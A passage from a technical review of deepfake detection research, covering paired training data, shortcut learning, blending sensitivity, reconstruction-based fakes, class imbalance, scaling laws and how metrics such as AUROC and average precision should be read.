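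Differences of about a point between the limited methods are too small to rank them. The finished CLIP version of GenD scores 92.1% in this table but averages 91.6% over five runs on the same 13 datasets.

In *Paired Geometric Supervision for Generalizable Deepfake Detection*, Collins, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked validation AUROC during training. With DINOv3 as the encoder, their LoRA detector peaked after about three epochs, then lost 0.16 percentage points per epoch. A version that trained only normalization layers peaked around epoch 17 and hardly declined afterwards. LoRA can therefore work well, but the designer has to know when to stop training. GenD's designers used a validation set from four other deepfake collections to decide when to stop.

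### Paired and unpaired training sets

To measure the effect of pairing, Yermakov and colleagues built 20 paired and 20 unpaired training sets from FF++. All the sets contained the same authentic videos and the same number of fakes. In a paired set, every fake had the same background as one of the authentic videos, while in an unpaired set none did.

Detectors trained on paired sets had a mean AUROC of 90.0% over the 14 test datasets, compared with 85.3% for unpaired sets. Pairing helped on every dataset. The gain was 10.5 percentage points on Celeb-DF-v2, 9.3 on the first version of DeepSpeak and 8.1 on Celeb-DF++, but only 0.7 on the Deepfake Detection Challenge and 1.0 on FaceShifter, where it was smaller than the variation between training sets.

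The unpaired sets had more varied scenes because their fakes came from different footage than their authentic videos, so a lack of variety can't explain the lower scores. The training curves suggest that the networks learned shortcuts. On unpaired data, they separated real from fake training videos sooner, but their validation AUROC was lower and fell as training continued. The same pattern appeared when the team used CLIP instead of Perception Encoder, and when it built the training sets from FakeAVCeleb or Celeb-DF-v2.

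The likelihood ratio from the first section shows why pairing has this effect. Suppose a network measures two things in a video: the scene b, which includes the background, lighting and person, and the traces of forgery t. The ratio then splits into two factors:

p(b, t | fake) / p(b, t | real) = [p(b | fake) / p(b | real)] × [p(t | b, fake) / p(t | b, real)].

In paired data, each scene is equally common among fake and authentic videos, so the first factor is always 1. The network can lower its loss only by learning the second factor, which compares traces within the same scene. FF++ has four fakes for every authentic video, but the first factor is still 1 as long as that proportion is the same for every scene. In unpaired data, each scene occurs only among fakes or only among authentic videos, so the first factor is either zero or infinite, and a network can classify the whole training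 set by memorising backgrounds.

This cancellation works best if both members of a pair are in the same training batch, the small group of images that the network processes before each update. Otherwise, one update may teach the network to link a background with forgery, and a later one may have to undo it. *Suppressing Forgery-Specific Shortcuts for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses such batches, with 1,000 pairs from each forgery program so that no program dominates.

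### Shortcuts that pairing may not remove

A detector can do well on unmatched test data by using a shortcut that would fail on paired data. *FairTalking-Bench* (2026), a collection of talking-head videos, includes a test in which the authentic and fake videos show the same people and the generator is unchanged. Existing detectors did worse on this test than on the unmatched version, and they also did worse on a larger set from 126 participants, with 378 authentic videos and 3,024 fakes. *FairTalking-Bench* concludes that detectors may use identity as a clue, but matching people may also match their cameras and surroundings, so identity is not the only possible explanation.

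Two videos of the same scene can still differ in how software has processed them. *Pulse or Provenance* (2026) gives an example from detectors that look for a pulse, which slightly changes the colour of the skin with each heartbeat. After training on authentic and fake videos from Celeb-DF++, these detectors labelled at least 99% of the authentic videos in FF++ as fake, because they had learned to recognise where a video came from.

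Colour changes in the background alone gave an AUROC of 95.0% on one face-swap program, SimSwap, and about 75% to 77% on five others, even though a background has no pulse for a detector to measure. Colour changes in the face gave between 94.5% and 100% on the same six programs. The forger's program could introduce a difference across the whole frame when it writes a new video file. Pairing real and fake videos doesn't remove this difference, because the program has altered the fake's background too. Designers can reduce it by compressing both videos in each pair the same way before training.

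### Learning the change from authentic to fake

An ordinary classifier uses pairs only indirectly, because the loss treats every image separately. OrthoPairGTL, the detector from Collins and colleagues, also trains on the difference between the two members. Write z_r for the features of an authentic frame and z_f for those of its fake, both scaled to length 1. The direction from one to the other is

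v = (z_f − z_r) / ‖z_f − z_r‖.

The method splits each vector into its position along v and a remainder at right angles to v. The two remainders are always identical, because the vectors differ only along v. One loss then asks for a minimum distance m between the positions:

L = max(0, m − (z_f·v − z_r·v))².

The difference between the positions equals the distance ‖z_f − z_r‖, so this loss only pushes the real and fake videos in each pair apart. The greatest possible distance is 2, and with m = 1.5 the loss has no effect once the angle between them exceeds 97 degrees.

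A second loss is meant to keep the network from treating every change as a forgery. The program matches each authentic face with the most similar other authentic face in the batch. A small classifier uses the direction, distance and angle between two faces to distinguish authentic-to-fake changes from changes between two authentic faces. A penalty keeps the changes between authentic faces small. Other terms spread the features over the sphere and, in one version, make forgeries within the same video move in similar directions. None of this is needed after training, so the detector can classify a single unpaired video.

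Training lowered the mean cosine similarity between a fake and its original from 0.94 to 0.38 on videos from the second version of DeepSpeak, which was not in the training data. The gains in detection were smaller. Collins and colleagues tested released detectors and their own on 17 datasets, using the same face crops. The best older detector was the DINOv3 version of GenD, at 91.6%.

| OrthoPairGTL version | No pair losses | All pair losses |
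|---|---|---|
| Normalization layers only | 91.3% | 92.0% |
| LoRA | 92.2% | 92.8% |

The best version beat GenD on 13 of the 17 datasets (p = 0.015 in a test on the 17 differences). But LoRA without pair losses already beat GenD by 0.7 points, and adding the losses gained about 0.6 more. When only the normalization layers were trained, using just the loss that pushes pairs apart gave 92.4%, higher than the full set of losses. Paired data seems to provide most of the benefit even when the loss ignores which images belong together.

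In *Revisiting Cross-Reconstruction for Generalizable Deepfake Detection*, Yang, Zhao and Wang (2026) pair different manipulations of the same footage. They divide FF++ into one group of videos made with the two face-swap programs and another of authentic videos and those made with the two reenactment programs. Each training pair consists of matching frames from two videos in the same group, so an authentic frame can be paired with a reenactment.

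The network describes each frame with two sets of features, one for content and one for forgery traces. It then exchanges the traces within the pair, and a decoder tries to rebuild the frames. If the content of both frames is the same, frame j's content combined with frame i's traces should give frame i. The decoder does not have to rebuild the full picture, only the fine detail

x − G(x),

where G is a blur, and only inside the areas that a forger has altered in either frame.

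The table shows mean AUROCs over five datasets for single frames, calculated from the published results.

| Frames that exchange traces | Decoder rebuilds full picture | Decoder rebuilds fine detail |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic and fake | 85.6% | 88.4% |
| Different manipulations | 90.1% | 90.7% |

The detector scored 88.0% without any exchange, so exchanging traces between authentic frames and fakes and rebuilding the full picture made it worse. One likely reason is that a face swap changes the person, so the network would have to store the new person's face among the "traces" to turn an authentic frame into its swapped version. Two swaps of the same footage already show the same face and differ mainly in how the programs made it.

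This does not contradict the GenD experiment, because authentic counterparts remain in the training data in both cases and Yang and colleagues changed only which frames exchange traces. They also used a single random seed, so the half-point difference in the bottom row may be due to chance.

### What detectors trained on FF++ respond to

Pairing removes most differences other than the forgery, but a forgery can leave several kinds of trace. A network may learn the generator's pattern or the signs that a face was pasted in. Every fake in FF++ is composited, so signs of pasting are always available. In the Alpha Blending study, Yermakov and colleagues investigated how much detectors depend on them.

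They began by replacing the fakes in nine test datasets with self-blended images, which contain no generator output. If detectors recognised only generators, they would score about 50%. Three detectors that had trained on FF++, and had never encountered a self-blended image, gave these mean AUROCs:

| Detector | Ordinary blending | Poisson blending | Laplacian blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenD, with Perception Encoder | 97.6% | 97.7% | 95.1% |
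| Forensics Adapter | 97.4% | 95.0% | 91.0% |
| FS-VFM | 90.6% | 92.1% | 84.0% |

Laplacian blending mixes coarse and fine detail separately to hide the join. The high scores in all three columns suggest that the detectors respond to compositing in general, not just the formula used for ordinary self-blended images. FS-VFM, whose encoder learned from unlabelled faces before training on deepfakes, is less sensitive than the others but still ranks most self-blended images as fake.

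Blending alone can trigger a detector, but the detector may not need it to recognise an actual deepfake. To test this, researchers retrained Perception Encoder on FF++ with 720 extra self-blended images. Without them, the mean AUROC over 15 test datasets was 89.3%. It rose to 91.1% when the extra images were labelled fake and fell to 82.8% when they were labelled authentic. The authentic labels meant the network had to learn that blending alone does not make a face fake, so it lost a clue it had been using. The largest losses were 13.3 percentage points on the second version of DeepSpeak and 12.7 on FaceShifter.

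An AUROC of 82.8% is still well above chance, so the retrained network either used other clues or had not completely unlearned this one. The mask edge also may not explain the whole drop. Self-blended images have mismatched colours, uneven sharpness and slightly misplaced features too, and labelling them authentic discourages the network from using any of these. Labelling other kinds of blends authentic had a weaker effect, reducing the mean to 88.2% for Poisson blends and 87.3% for Laplacian blends.

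A third experiment separated the effect of the edge from that of the brightness mismatch. The researchers took 178 authentic Celeb-DF videos, brightened the face and pasted it back into the same frame with either a sharp or a blurred edge. The authentic group included videos brightened all over by the same amount, so brightness alone could not distinguish authentic videos from fakes.

With a sharp edge, brightening the face by 10% was enough for GenD to reach an AUROC above 96%. With a blurred edge, it needed an increase of about 60% to do as well. Effort and Forensics Adapter reached only about 80% and 78% with a sharp edge and a 10% increase, but both reached about 98% with a 20% increase. FS-VFM was again an exception, as its AUROC levelled off near 75% even when the researchers doubled the brightness of the face.

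These edits were uncompressed, and compression might hide some of the edge. Even so, the result suggests that lightening a face in a photo editor could trigger the same response as forging one, so a high score from such a detector is not evidence that anyone used a generator.

A detector's dependence on blending also affects which deepfakes it misses. The second version of DeepSpeak contains fakes from three programs that paste the altered region back into the frame and three that do not. The averages below come from the published AUROCs for each program.

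| Detector | Three programs that paste | Three programs that do not |
|---|---|---|
| BlenD, trained on self-blended images | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| GenD, with Perception Encoder | 90.6% | 70.8% |
| FS-VFM | 87.0% | 74.7% |

The detector that relies most explicitly on blending has the largest gap, and FS-VFM has the smallest. The programs differ in other ways too, so pasting may not explain the whole gap. On RedFace, a set of still images, GenD scored 99.6% on face swaps and 23.9% on fully synthetic faces.

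### Pairs for fully synthetic faces

A fully synthetic image has no authentic original, so pairing it is harder. A generator can make an image from a photograph's caption, but the result will show a different scene and may have a different size. Sundara Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024) found a simpler way in *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*. They pass authentic images through part of the generator and use the reconstructions as fakes.

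The method works for latent diffusion models, which include Stable Diffusion and many other recent generators. These models do not remove noise from the pixels directly. They work on a compressed code, and the decoder d of an autoencoder turns the finished code into an image. The matching encoder e can compress an authentic image x, so the fake partner is

x′ = d(e(x)).

The reconstruction shows the same scene at the same size as the original, but it contains traces left by the decoder. Every image from the generator passes through the same decoder, so a detector that learns these traces should also recognise images made from a text prompt. Unlike OC-FakeDect, the detector needs no autoencoder after training.

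An earlier detector was trained without matched pairs, on fakes that were all 256 × 256 pixels and authentic photographs that were often larger. The training program cut a random area from each image and resized it to 256 × 256. This never shrank a piece of a fake, but it did shrink large pieces of photographs, so traces of shrinking indicated that an image was authentic. Sundara Rajan and colleagues found that the detector's classification of an image could change when they saved the image at a different resolution.

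Sundara Rajan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 179,257 photographs and the same number of reconstructions. Making the fakes took about a tenth of the computation needed to generate images in the usual way, because each needed only one pass through the autoencoder. The detector matched or outperformed the best existing detectors on several newer latent diffusion models. It also worked on natural-looking images after training on abstract computer graphics and their reconstructions, which suggests that the difference within each pair matters more than what the images show. But the reconstructions have to be accurate. They think an earlier attempt with generative adversarial networks failed because its reconstructions were inaccurate.

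This detector did not transfer well to faces. In the TwinD comparison, Yermakov and colleagues measured a mean AUROC of 68.4% across the five fully synthetic face datasets, with scores ranging from 93.5% on TalkingHeadBench to 40.0% on MintVid. Two other detectors trained on reconstructions of general photographs also did poorly, averaging 72.3% and 73.8%.

TwinD applies the idea to video frames of faces, using the autoencoder from CogVideoX, a video generator. Its random mask restores the authentic pixels in up to 90% of the image. The restored area consists of random cells in a 32 × 32 grid half the time and irregular blobs otherwise. This teaches the network to find decoder traces even when they cover only part of a frame, and should make it less dependent on one decoder. Both members of a pair get exactly the same random blurring, recolouring and compression.

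These reconstructions make up about a third of TwinD's training pairs, FF++ fakes another third, and simple blends similar to self-blended images the rest. TwinD averaged 98.1% on the ten composited datasets and 95.6% on the five fully synthetic ones, where GenD had averaged 78.1%. On the DF26 clips, it scored 95.8%, far above the earlier detectors. When trained without the FF++ fakes, TwinD still averaged 94.3% over all 19 datasets, higher than any of the 15 earlier detectors in the comparison.

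## Training with few or unbalanced samples

GenD learned from 2,880 fake videos made with four programs. A team that has to respond to a new generator may have only a few of its images, and a team that works with an unusual camera may have few authentic faces. Even when there is plenty of both, one class is usually larger, because a forger's software can turn one authentic video into many fakes. The effect depends on the kind of training:

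| Problem | One-class | Pseudo-fakes | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few fakes | Training unaffected | Training unaffected | The network may learn only those few images or generators |
| Few authentic faces | Unfamiliar authentic faces look abnormal | Less variety in both classes | The network may memorise individual sources |
| Unequal classes in training | Does not arise | The designer chooses the ratio | Scores shift towards the larger class |
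| Unequal classes in testing | Accuracy and precision change, AUROC does not | Same | Same |

### Adapting to a new generator with a handful of fakes

A few examples can greatly improve a supervised detector. *Harnessing CLIP and DINO* (2026) presents a set of 8,807 fake faces from eight recent generators. Before training on any of these faces, every detector tested recognised fewer than half of them on average. The paper's own detector, UCF-Net, reached 94.47% after training on five faces per generator, 96.22% with ten and 99.57% with 100. With five faces per generator, a competing detector, SPSL, scored 0.15 percentage points higher than UCF-Net, so the examples seem to have mattered more than the detector's design.

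However, every test image was fake, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Some of the gain could come from a lower effective threshold. In the one-feature example, a threshold that flags 1% of authentic faces catches 37% of generator A's fakes. Lowering it to 0.40 catches 94.5% of them without any new information about forgery, but also flags 34% of authentic faces. For the same reason, a detector that finds fewer than half of the fakes may have too high a threshold for these generators, rather than be guessing as the paper suggests.

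The adapted detectors had also been trained on fakes from all eight generators, so their scores do not measure how well they would detect fakes from a ninth. Adapting a detector this way may worsen its results on authentic faces or on fakes from older generators, so both should be tested again.

FTNet, described in *Leveraging Failed Samples* (2025), needs no retraining. It takes features from the middle layers of CLIP for a few labelled images, stores them in a cache and uses them to classify new images. Its accuracy therefore depends on how well those few images represent a generator's output.

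### Deep SAD

A designer with many authentic faces and a few fakes can also add the fakes to a one-class detector. Deep SAD, introduced in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019), extends Deep SVDD, which trains a network φ to place authentic faces close to a centre c. For n authentic faces xᵢ and m known fakes yⱼ, the loss is

1/(n + m) · [Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + η · Σ 1/‖φ(yⱼ) − c‖²] + a regularisation term.

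*From Unsupervised to Semi-supervised Anomaly Detection Methods for HRRP Targets* (2021) gives this form of the loss and applies it to radar signals. η sets the weight of the known fakes. With η = 1, a fake at a squared distance of 0.1 from the centre adds 10 to the second sum, and one at 4 adds 0.25. Subtracting the squared distance would also push fakes away, but the loss could fall without limit. The inverse never goes below zero, and it worked best of the penalties the Deep SAD researchers tried. Without known fakes, the loss is the same as for Deep SVDD.

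The known fakes can bias the boundary. Suppose the network is flexible enough to choose the squared distance d separately for each x. Ignoring regularisation, the expected loss at x is then proportional to

n · p(x | real) · d + η · m · p(x | known fake) / d,

and it is lowest when

d = √[(ηm/n) · p(x | known fake) / p(x | real)].

This is the square root of the supervised likelihood ratio, multiplied by a constant. A sufficiently flexible Deep SAD network would therefore rank faces in the same order as a supervised detector. If all the known fakes come from generator A, d is proportional to exp(x). A typical fake from A, at x = 2, then scores 7.4 times as high as an authentic face at x = 0, while a typical fake from B, at x = −2, scores 0.14 times as high. The original one-class detector would have caught half of B's fakes.

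In practice, the network's limits and the regularisation term prevent this extreme result, and a small η reduces the influence of the known fakes. According to the Deep SAD paper, the loss does not assume that anomalies form a cluster, so known fakes can lie in several directions from the centre. However, no term in the loss moves unknown fakes away from the centre.

*Deep Random Projection Outlyingness for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2021) tested Deep SAD on small pictures of clothing, with labelled anomalies from two randomly chosen classes. When normal data came from one class, the AUROC was 87.7% without labelled anomalies, 88.1% when they made up 1% of the training set and 90.4% when they made up 10%. With three normal classes, the corresponding figures were 78.3%, 83.5% and 84.5%. The standard deviations were between four and six percentage points, so the smaller gains are uncertain,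 and the test did not include faces. Before using Deep SAD on deepfakes, a designer should leave each known generator out of training in turn and check that adding fakes from the other generators does not reduce detection of the omitted one.

### Too few authentic faces

A one-class detector cannot learn what is normal from a small or narrow sample. In the Gaussian model described earlier, the covariance matrix of D features can be inverted only if the training set contains more than D faces, so DiffFake's 1,792 features would need at least 1,793 faces.

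Just above this minimum, the model fits its own training faces much better than new ones. If the features are Gaussian and the n faces are independent, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a new authentic face averages

D · (1 + 1/n) · (n − 1)/(n − D − 2).

Suppose a detector measures each face's squared Mahalanobis distance from the training mean, using 100 normally distributed features and a covariance estimated from 200 authentic faces. The average distance is 99.5 for the training faces but 204 for new authentic faces. A threshold that flagged 5% of the training faces would flag nearly every new authentic face. With 1,000 training faces, the average for new faces falls to 111. A designer with few faces should use fewer features and measure false alarms on people who were not in the training set. Extra frames from the same video add little because they are not independent.

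One-class training with very few people can work if training and test conditions are the same. In *Anomaly Detection-Based Unknown Face Presentation Attack Detection*, Baweja, Oza and colleagues (2020) studied a related problem, detecting printed photographs or screens that an attacker holds up to a face-recognition camera. On three of their four datasets, they trained with authentic videos of only 10 to 20 people. With so few people, a network's features mainly describe who is in the picture, so they added a loss that pulls the features of all authentic faces together regardless of identity. A small classifier then learned to separate these features from random vectors drawn close to their average. They report better results than earlier one-class methods, but the authentic test faces came from the same datasets as the training faces. They chose one-class training because of earlier work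 arguing that two-class detectors can be biased towards the attacks used in training, a risk that also applies to Deep SAD.

Yermakov and colleagues, who designed BlenD, measured how many authentic faces are enough when training with pseudo-fakes. They took up to 10, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 or 5,000 authentic images from each of 50 sources and made one self-blended image from each image. They drew eight random subsets of each size and repeated the experiment with CLIP, DINOv3 and Perception Encoder. The mean AUROC on other datasets rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, so each doubling brought a similar gain, until it levelled off near 5,000 authentic images in total, or about 100 per source. Results also varied less between subsets as the subsets grew. The final BlenD detector used 25,000 images, well past that point.

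The number of sources was always 50, so the curve does not show how much variety helps. A rough comparison is possible with another experiment, in which the same team trained Perception Encoder on authentic faces from single datasets, with self-blended images as the fakes. The averages below are calculated from the team's published results on the 13 datasets on which all three detectors were tested.

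| Source of the authentic faces | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| FF++ | 87.2% |
| FFIW | 91.6% |
| 50 sources in ScaleDF (BlenD) | 91.8% |

FFIW, a single dataset of varied YouTube videos, was nearly as useful as 50 sources. The amount of data also differed, and FFIW contributed to the validation set, so the comparison isn't a controlled test of variety. But it suggests that a designer who edits authentic faces can get most of the benefit without collecting dozens of datasets.

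Supervised training can also work with few authentic faces. In the same series of experiments, the team used only the first frame of each video, which yielded 720 authentic images from FF++. Training on these and the FF++ fakes gave a mean AUROC of 88.8% on 14 other datasets. Yermakov and colleagues found no significant improvement from using 32 frames per video. The comparable version of GenD, which used 32, had averaged 91.0% on the same datasets, although other differences in training may explain the higher score.

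### More images or more variety

ScaleDF, the source of BlenD's authentic faces, also contains fakes. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Deepfake Detection*, assembled it from 51 datasets of authentic faces, which they call real domains, and the output of 102 methods for making fakes. They set aside 46 domains and 88 methods for training. In one experiment, they trained on all the fakes but only 5 to 32 of the domains. In another, they used all the authentic images but only 11 to 64 of the methods. They made ten random selections of each size, trained a medium-sized image network on each and averaged the AUROC over seven test sets. Both sets of results closely followed a power law,

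1 − AUROC = A · N^(−α),

where N is the number of domains or methods.

| What N counts | A | α | Fall in 1 − AUROC when N doubles | N needed for an AUROC of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real domains | 0.729 | 0.476 | 28% | about 280 |
| Fake methods | 0.618 | 0.375 | 23% | about 820 |

The last column follows from the published coefficients, while Wang and colleagues give about 300 domains or 700 methods. Both sets of estimates are around ten times larger than the largest selections they tested, and a power law that holds up to 64 methods may not hold up to 800.

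The number of images had much less effect. Using only a tenth of the authentic images, but from all the domains, reduced the AUROC from 88.6% to 87.9%. Using a tenth of the fakes from all the methods reduced it to 87.6%. When the researchers reduced both classes together, the results fitted

1 − AUROC = 0.112 + 21,000 · (N + 134,000)^(−0.915),

where N is now the number of images. However large N becomes, the AUROC in this formula cannot exceed 88.8%, and the gains were already small beyond ten million images.

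In both ScaleDF and BlenD, therefore, adding images from the same sources eventually stops helping, but at very different training set sizes. For a thousandth of the ScaleDF training set, or about 14,000 images, the formula gives an AUROC of about 50%, whereas BlenD's curve had already levelled off by then. The tasks were also very different, since BlenD adjusts a small part of a large pretrained network to recognise one kind of editing, while the ScaleDF network was trained on the output of 88 methods.

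Training on varied fakes does not always work as well as BlenD's more specific training. On Google's DeepFakeDetection videos, the ScaleDF network scored 79.3% and BlenD 97.1%. On Celeb-DF-v2, the ScaleDF network scored slightly higher, at 91.5% to 90.0%. BlenD has a larger network and averages its scores over 32 frames, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data.

The type of data added also matters. Removing FF++ from ScaleDF took away only one domain and four methods, but it reduced the AUROC on Celeb-DF-v2 from 91.5% to 86.8%, while results on newer test sets barely changed. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) describes a detector for several kinds of fake image that got worse with more data. Adding about 14 million ScaleDF images to the 2.3 million face forgeries in its training set lowered its AUROC on deepfake test sets by 4.9%. The paper attributes this to the balance,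 quality and fit of the combined data.

Designers who can't collect more sources can still vary the images they have. Randomly compressing the ScaleDF training images raised the mean AUROC from 81.8% to 87.8%. This gain was much larger than the loss from discarding 90% of either the real or the fake images.

### Unequal classes in training

FF++ has four fakes per authentic video, which multiplies the odds of "fake" by four. This does not change the ranking of faces, but it makes the usual rule of flagging a face when its probability of being fake exceeds 50% flag many more authentic faces. For generator A, the cut-off would be x = 1 with equal classes, which flags 16% of authentic faces and 84% of fakes. With four fakes per authentic face, the cut-off falls to 0.31, which flags 38% of authentic faces and 95% of fakes.

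If the network estimates probabilities accurately, the designer can correct this after training by dividing the odds by four. For example, a reported probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which become 1 to 1 after the division, or 50%.

Reweighting makes the correction during training. *PulseGuard* (2026) uses the loss

−(1/N) · Σ [w · y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)],

where y is 1 for a fake and 0 for an authentic face, p is the predicted probability of a fake, and w is the number of authentic samples divided by the number of fakes. For FF++, w is 720/2,880 = 0.25, so the 2,880 fakes together count as much as the 720 authentic videos. Reweighting has little effect once a network classifies all its training samples correctly and confidently, because the weights then multiply losses that are close to zero.

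Resampling changes how often each class appears in training. Oversampling repeats authentic faces, which makes them easier to memorise, while undersampling discards fakes. FF++ has four fakes for each authentic video, so a better option is to use every authentic video in each pass through the data, together with one of its fakes chosen at random. Every batch is then balanced and keeps each fake with its original, and over many passes the network trains on nearly all the fakes. Self-blended training is balanced from the start if the program makes one pseudo-fake for each authentic face.

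Few experiments isolate the ratio of authentic to fake samples, but the closest ones suggest it has little effect on how well a detector ranks fakes above authentic faces. Going by its totals, ScaleDF has about 1.5 fakes per authentic image. Wang and colleagues trained on two reduced versions, one with about 15 fakes per authentic image and the other with about 6.6 authentic images per fake, and AUROC fell by only 0.7 and 1.0 percentage points, respectively. Some of that loss may come from having less data. *Improving Generalization in Deepfake Detection with Face Foundation Models and Metric Learning* (2025) combined five datasets and sampled 304,000 authentic faces and 287,000 fakes. Training on the full, unbalanced collection took much longer and gave no improvement.

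*PairCLIP-SWA* (Nakib, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) imitates paired data by matching each of 42,690 authentic images with the most similar unused fake, as measured by CLIP. This kept 19.5% of the 219,470 fakes. The researchers rejected SMOTE, which creates new samples by interpolating between existing ones, because an invented face is not an authentic one. Training with the matched fakes gave an accuracy of 95.67%, compared with 93.36% for randomly chosen fakes. But the two runs also differed in how much of the network was trained, and a programming error darkened the images almost to black before CLIP compared them. The result is therefore not good evidence that matching by similarity helps.

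A network trained on balanced data can still make unbalanced errors. In a second experiment by Nakib and colleagues, on images derived from the OpenForensics dataset, the version of the network with the best validation accuracy recognised 97.8% of authentic validation images but only 78.9% of authentic test images. It detected about 99% of the fakes in both sets. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat poor image quality as a sign of forgery, because its training images were never artificially degraded. Averaging the network's weights over several epochs reduced false alarms on authentic test images from 1,143 to 275, but raised the number of missed fakes from 73 to 296.

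*DailyBench* (2026) deliberately puts more fakes than authentic images in each batch because its detector tended to label too many images as real. *Robust AI-Generated Face Detection with Imbalanced Data* (2025) combines extra weight for difficult samples with a loss that rewards correct ranking and another that adjusts for class size, which requires knowing the class proportions. If a detector's only problem is that it predicts one class too often, moving the threshold is simpler than any of these methods.

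A one-class detector trains only on authentic faces, so it has no class ratio to balance, but some sources of those faces can still be underrepresented. SVDD with ν = 0.05 may leave up to 5% of its training faces outside the boundary, so if 3% of the faces come from one type of camera, all of that camera type's faces could fall outside. Sampling similar numbers of faces from each source reduces this risk.

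### Unequal classes in testing

True-positive and false-positive rates are each calculated from a single class, so they don't depend on how many samples the other class has. Class sizes affect the AUROC only through random variation. Accuracy and precision do depend on class sizes. Precision is the share of samples assigned to the positive class (the class of interest) that actually belong to it.

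FakeAVCeleb is an extreme case of imbalance. The version that Yermakov and colleagues used to test GenD had 500 authentic videos and 20,544 usable fakes, so a program that labelled every video fake would have an accuracy of 97.6%. A detector that recognised 90% of the authentic videos and 99% of the fakes would label 450 authentic videos and 205 fakes as authentic. Its precision would be 69% if "authentic" were the positive class and 99.8% if "fake" were.

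GenD's CLIP version had an AUROC of 96.0% on this dataset but an average precision of only 76.7%. Average precision summarises the whole ranking. For P positive samples, it is

AP = (1/P) · Σₖ k/(k + fₖ),

where fₖ is the number of negative samples ranked above the k-th positive one. A random ranking has an average precision close to the share of positives in the test set.

The paper's results do not state which class was positive, but the formula settles it. If fakes were positive, a random ranking would score about 97.6%. Even the worst possible ranking, with all 500 authentic videos above every fake, would score

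(1/20,544) · Σₖ k/(k + 500) ≈ 90.9%.

A score of 76.7% is therefore impossible with fakes as the positive class, so authentic videos must have been the positive class. A random ranking would then score about 2.4%, which makes 76.7% a much better result than it first appears. GenD's 72.7% on PolyGlotFake and 58.5% on Celeb-DF++ are also below the lowest possible scores for fakes, so they must also treat authentic videos as positive.

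This also affects how to read the paper's supplement, which lists true-positive rates at false-positive rates of 1% and 5%. If authentic videos are the positive class there too, these rates are the shares of authentic videos recognised when 1% or 5% of fakes pass as authentic. A reader would normally take them for the shares of fakes caught.

The F1 score, which combines precision with the true-positive rate, has the same weakness. *Herd Mentality in Augmentation* (2024) reports that giving fakes 1.85 times the weight of authentic faces raised F1 by 4.46% on Celeb-DF-v2. The training set was balanced, but the test set had 13,543 fake images and 1,415 authentic ones. If fakes were the positive class, a detector that labeled every image fake would have an F1 score of 95%, so the improvement may only mean that the detector labeled more images as fake.

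A paper that reports precision, average precision or F1 should name the positive class and give its share of the test set. Anyone who plans to use the detector can then recalculate precision for the share of fakes they expect, which is usually far lower than in these datasets.

A small class also makes the AUROC less certain. Celeb-DF++ has 5,239 usable fakes but only 178 authentic videos. For GenD's AUROC of 85.9% on this dataset, the usual approximation gives a standard error of about one percentage point. Nearly all of that error is due to the small number of authentic videos, so adding thousands more fakes would hardly reduce it. Differences of a point or two between detectors on this dataset may therefore be due to chance.

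## Testing on generators absent from training

The closest comparison between actual deepfakes and pseudo-fakes as training material comes from the Alpha Blending study. Yermakov and colleagues trained Perception Encoder twice on each of five datasets, using the same authentic faces both times. One run used the dataset's own fakes (its native fakes), and the other used an equal number of self-blended images made from its authentic faces. Two of the five training sets are versions of DeepSpeak, a collection of footage of people talking in front of webcams. They tested every network on 15 datasets. The figures are AUROCs.

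| Training dataset | Native fakes, mean on the 14 other datasets | Self-blended, same 14 | Native fakes, on the training dataset's own test videos | Self-blended, same videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FF++ (2019) | 88.8% | 87.6% | 96.9% | 91.7% |
| FFIW (2021) | 81.5% | 91.7% | 99.4% | 97.6% |
| DeepSpeak v1.1 (2024) | 82.0% | 90.7% | 99.9% | 90.8% |
| DeepSpeak v2.0 (2025) | 67.6% | 90.0% | 99.6% | 80.1% |
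| Celeb-DF++ (2025) | 74.5% | 89.6% | 95.3% | 86.0% |

Native fakes always gave better results than self-blended images on the dataset they came from, by 2 to 20 percentage points. It therefore makes sense for a team that knows which program it faces, and has footage from the same source, to train on that program's output. On other datasets, self-blended images did better in four cases out of five, by 9 to 22 points. The choice of dataset also mattered much less with self-blended images, whose means were all within about four points of each other.

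The published means make training on native fakes look slightly better than it is, because some of the "other" datasets resemble the training data. The two versions of DeepSpeak have similar footage and share some forgery programs, and the network trained on v2.0's fakes scored 98.4% on v1.1. Without v1.1, its mean falls to 65.2%, while the self-blended version stays at 90.0%. Celeb-DF++ has a similar overlap. According to *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026), its test videos include the whole Celeb-DF-v2 test set, so that set is hardly new material for a network trained on Celeb-DF++.

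Model selection may have had the opposite effect. BlenD's validation set contains videos from all of these training datasets except FF++. If Yermakov and colleagues also used it here, its fakes resembled the training fakes in exactly the four cases where training on native fakes gave poor results. Overfitting is harder to detect with such a set, so the researchers may have kept versions of those four networks that had trained for too long.

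### Why FF++ is the exception

Yermakov and colleagues attribute the FF++ result to the type of trace, since the dataset's composited fakes teach a network to look for blending, much as self-blended images do. But FF++ also pairs real and fake images, as does any set of self-blended images. Replacing native fakes with self-blended ones can therefore change both the traces and the pairing.

The other four datasets differ in how closely their authentic and fake videos match. Celeb-DF++ reuses the authentic videos from Celeb-DF-v2, from which GenD's designers drew paired training sets. According to *Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads from Facial Biometric Anomalies*, the authentic and fake footage in the first version of DeepSpeak shows the same people. The second version adds avatars, which a program animates from a single still image, so they have no authentic video with matching movements.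 FFIW's test set has 1,738 authentic videos and 1,738 fakes, which is consistent with one fake per original but does not prove it.

Pairing alone was not enough for Celeb-DF++, whose native fakes gave the second-lowest mean. Yermakov and colleagues saw something similar while developing GenD. Even with paired data, networks trained on Celeb-DF-v2 or FakeAVCeleb overfitted faster and had lower validation scores than those trained on FF++. Pairing gained 4.7 points on FF++, about half of the smallest gap among the other four datasets and a fifth of the largest, so it is probably not the whole explanation. This comparison is rough because pairing could matter more in a dataset with easier shortcuts.

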